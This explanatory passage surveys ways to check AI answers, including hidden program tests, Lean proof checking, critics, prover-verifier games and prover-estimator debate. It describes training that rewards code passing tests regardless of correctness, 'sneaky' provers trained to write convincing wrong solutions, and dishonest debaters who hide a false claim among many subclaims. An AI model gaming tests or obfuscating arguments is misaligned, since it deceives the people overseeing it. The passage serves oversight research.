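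A more serious problem is that training on approval can lower the entropy without improving the answers. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, this training shifted Llama-3-8b's replies about unspecified features from mostly uncertain to mostly yes. The published shares cover replies about many products, but if repeated replies about a single product were spread in the same way, the entropy would fall from 0.92 to 0.53 nats, even though the assistant knew no more about the product. Semantic entropy is therefore most useful against careless guessing and least useful where training has taught a model to make the same guess every time.

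### Hidden tests for programs

A check from outside the model can catch errors that the model cannot detect, because it doesn't depend on how sure or how consistent the model is. For example, developers can run the model's code on inputs it has not seen and compare the results with the correct ones.

Running more tests makes a faulty program much less likely to pass them all. If a program fails on 10% of possible inputs, it has a 59% chance of passing five randomly chosen tests but only a 3% chance of passing 34, the average number per problem in the benchmark that Wen and colleagues used. Human evaluators may do worse than random testing if they mostly try simple inputs, as the evaluators in that study did.

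Adding more tests still leaves some bugs undetected. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has a 97% chance of passing 34 random tests. Tests also become less informative if developers use them as a training reward, because training favours any program that passes them, whether or not it works on other inputs. Developers therefore need to keep some tests out of training and use them only to evaluate the finished model.

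### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics allows a stricter check that covers every case at once. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It concerns how waves concentrate, and implies roughly that extreme focusing can't last long. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that the models produced the final proof, for all dimensions, on 18 October. A version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, followed the next day.

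Lean's checker receives a formal statement, the definitions it uses, a proposed proof and the axioms the proof may use. It accepts the proof only if every step follows from what came before under fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on how confident the model is or how assertively it words its output.

A model could therefore find a valid proof without knowing whether the conjecture was true. It might submit thousands of random arguments to Lean, and if Lean accepted one, the theorem would be just as certain as if the model had been confident from the start. So an investigator doesn't need to know what OpenAI's models believed about local smoothing. A rejection is less informative, since it shows only that one argument fails and the conjecture may still be true.

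Specialists already rely on proof checkers such as Lean. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen, whose 2016 result was the starting point for an OpenAI proof, presumes that the proof is correct because it reportedly has a Lean version. He finds the document describing the model's reasoning interesting but opaque. Scientific American, reporting on a different OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid motion, wrote that certification in Lean all but guarantees correctness.

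Lean guarantees only the formal statement, so somebody still has to check that it means what people think it means. If the definitions in a theorem about waves accidentally contradicted each other, no wave would satisfy them, and Lean would accept the theorem even though it applied to no waves.

A correct formal statement may also cover less than the text around it. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres, spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the theorem checked in Lean establishes that at least one such sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture. The theorem doesn't cover the papers' broader results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. The Lean proof also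 follows a different route from the main paper, so checking it in Lean doesn't verify that paper's argument for even one sphere.

People can also be certain that a result is correct without understanding it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the local smoothing result, calls its manuscripts a form of raw research data. The company asked outside experts to organise groups of researchers who would work out what the results mean.

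Most questions people ask an assistant can't be settled by a proof checker such as Lean. Lean could confirm that a conclusion about a camera follows from its specification, but not that the specification is right. Someone would have to check the specification against a reliable source or test the camera in water.

### Critics and checkable explanations

Where no automatic check exists, people have to judge the answer. Developers can try to make this easier, for example by training a critic, a model that points out possible flaws in an answer, as Saunders and colleagues did for summaries. This approach assumes that finding a flaw is easier than producing a good answer. That is plausible for a contradiction or a bug, but less so for an isolated fact, because a critic that doesn't know whether the camera is waterproof can only point out that the assistant gave no source.

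Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check. To show why this might be necessary, they first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for getting the right answer to school mathematics problems. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling whether it was correct. So even a reward that is never wrong about the final answer can make the remaining errors harder to spot.

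Their alternative uses a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Training repeats two steps:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

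In the version that worked best, the reward for each solution depends on how the verifier's score compares with the average for that problem and role. A solution below the average gets −1, even if it suits the role, because the researchers gave priority to being convincing. One that scores 0.8 above the average gets 0.8 if it suits the role and −0.8 if it doesn't. Among solutions above the average, a wrong one in the helpful role is therefore penalized more the more convincing it is, which is the reverse of what happens when raters mistake assertiveness for accuracy.

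Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people became better and faster at judging them. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the original model's solutions. But the prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single subtle flaw, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. People also became worse at spotting the errors, although this result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such solutions to train critics. The prover doesn't have to identify its own mistake for this, because the label comes from the answer key.

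The method's main limitation is that both models need training problems with known answers, so any benefit on unsolved problems depends on the prover continuing to explain its answers the way it learned to in training. The models' relative size also matters. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool in later rounds.

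A clear explanation is also most useful when the reader can check its steps. Anyone with time can check a line of school arithmetic. But if an assistant explains clearly that a camera is waterproof because its seals withstand the pressure at 10 metres, the customer still has to find out whether the seals do.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In a debate, two models argue about an answer and a person judges between them. The person doesn't have to check the whole answer, because the debaters can narrow the dispute to something small. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One debater writes the code, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first defends the function by tracing its steps, the second disputes a single step that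 uses a library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

Evidence on whether debate helps human judges is mixed. Kirchner and colleagues cite one study that found no benefit for judges with limited time and another in which judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for either side. These and similar experiments mostly used questions about stories, with quotations the judges could trust, and debaters who had not seen the story would have been much less help to the judges.

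Debate also has a more basic weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many smaller claims so that neither side can tell which is wrong.

In a standard example, the dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but to identify it, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which is so hard for large numbers that some encryption relies on the difficulty. The dishonest debater can also divide any range the honest one challenges into smaller ranges and make the same claim about each.

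The judge sees a long argument and an opponent who insists that it contains a mistake but can't say where. A dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about a long argument that is correct. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks one at random has a 99.9% chance of picking a correct step.

The problem also occurs outside number theory. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered it in 2020 in experiments where people debated physics questions. It is closely related to the errors of models that don't know the truth, because the dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the argument fails. It is milder in one respect, since the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, while two copies of the uninformed camera assistant wouldn't.

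### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules for debate. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the mistake. The prover then picks a subclaim and can say that its probability is too high or too low. The debaters repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. The more the estimator's probabilities were wrong in the direction the prover named, the more the prover gains.

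Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims and one is false, but neither debater has any idea which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it then hides the possible error among ten further subclaims, the estimate for the next subclaim it picks is off by about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from obfuscation.

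The main theorem has two parts. In it, d is the number of rounds and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε.

- An honest prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question, whatever the estimator does, provided that it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument has a sensitivity of at most ρ.
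- Against any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average earnings to at most a/ρ^(d+1) + η, where a is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation.

The sensitivity condition rules out some good arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two-thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. In a chain of ten steps that must all be right, each step adds a chance of failure, so ρ is 10. An honest prover whose only argument is too sensitive can lose even though it is right. The researchers accept this because the rules can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated false one. An earlier version of the paper defined the condition incorrectly, which made the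 main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

The guarantee can also require a lot of computation. With a ρ of 4 and two rounds, a prover that is always right earns at least 1/64, or about 0.016, while one that is right 60% of the time earns at most 0.009 plus η. To separate them, η must be below about 0.006, and halving η roughly quadruples the bound on the estimator's computation. Doubling the number of subclaims per round from two to four multiplies that bound by 128. The theorem also assumes that the human judgement at the end is correct. It shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not whether ordinary training would produce one. The paper's abstract more accurately describes the method as mitigating obfuscation, while its title refers to avoiding it.

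For a model that doesn't know the truth, the most important condition is that the prover can answer every subclaim. The camera assistant can't, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that debate would lead it to the right answer. But the limit on the prover's reward still applies. However convincing the assistant's arguments are, if it is wrong about many cameras, a good enough estimator will keep its average reward below a reliable prover's. Developers who saw such a low average would know not to trust the assistant's answers about cameras in general, but they wouldn't know which ones were wrong.
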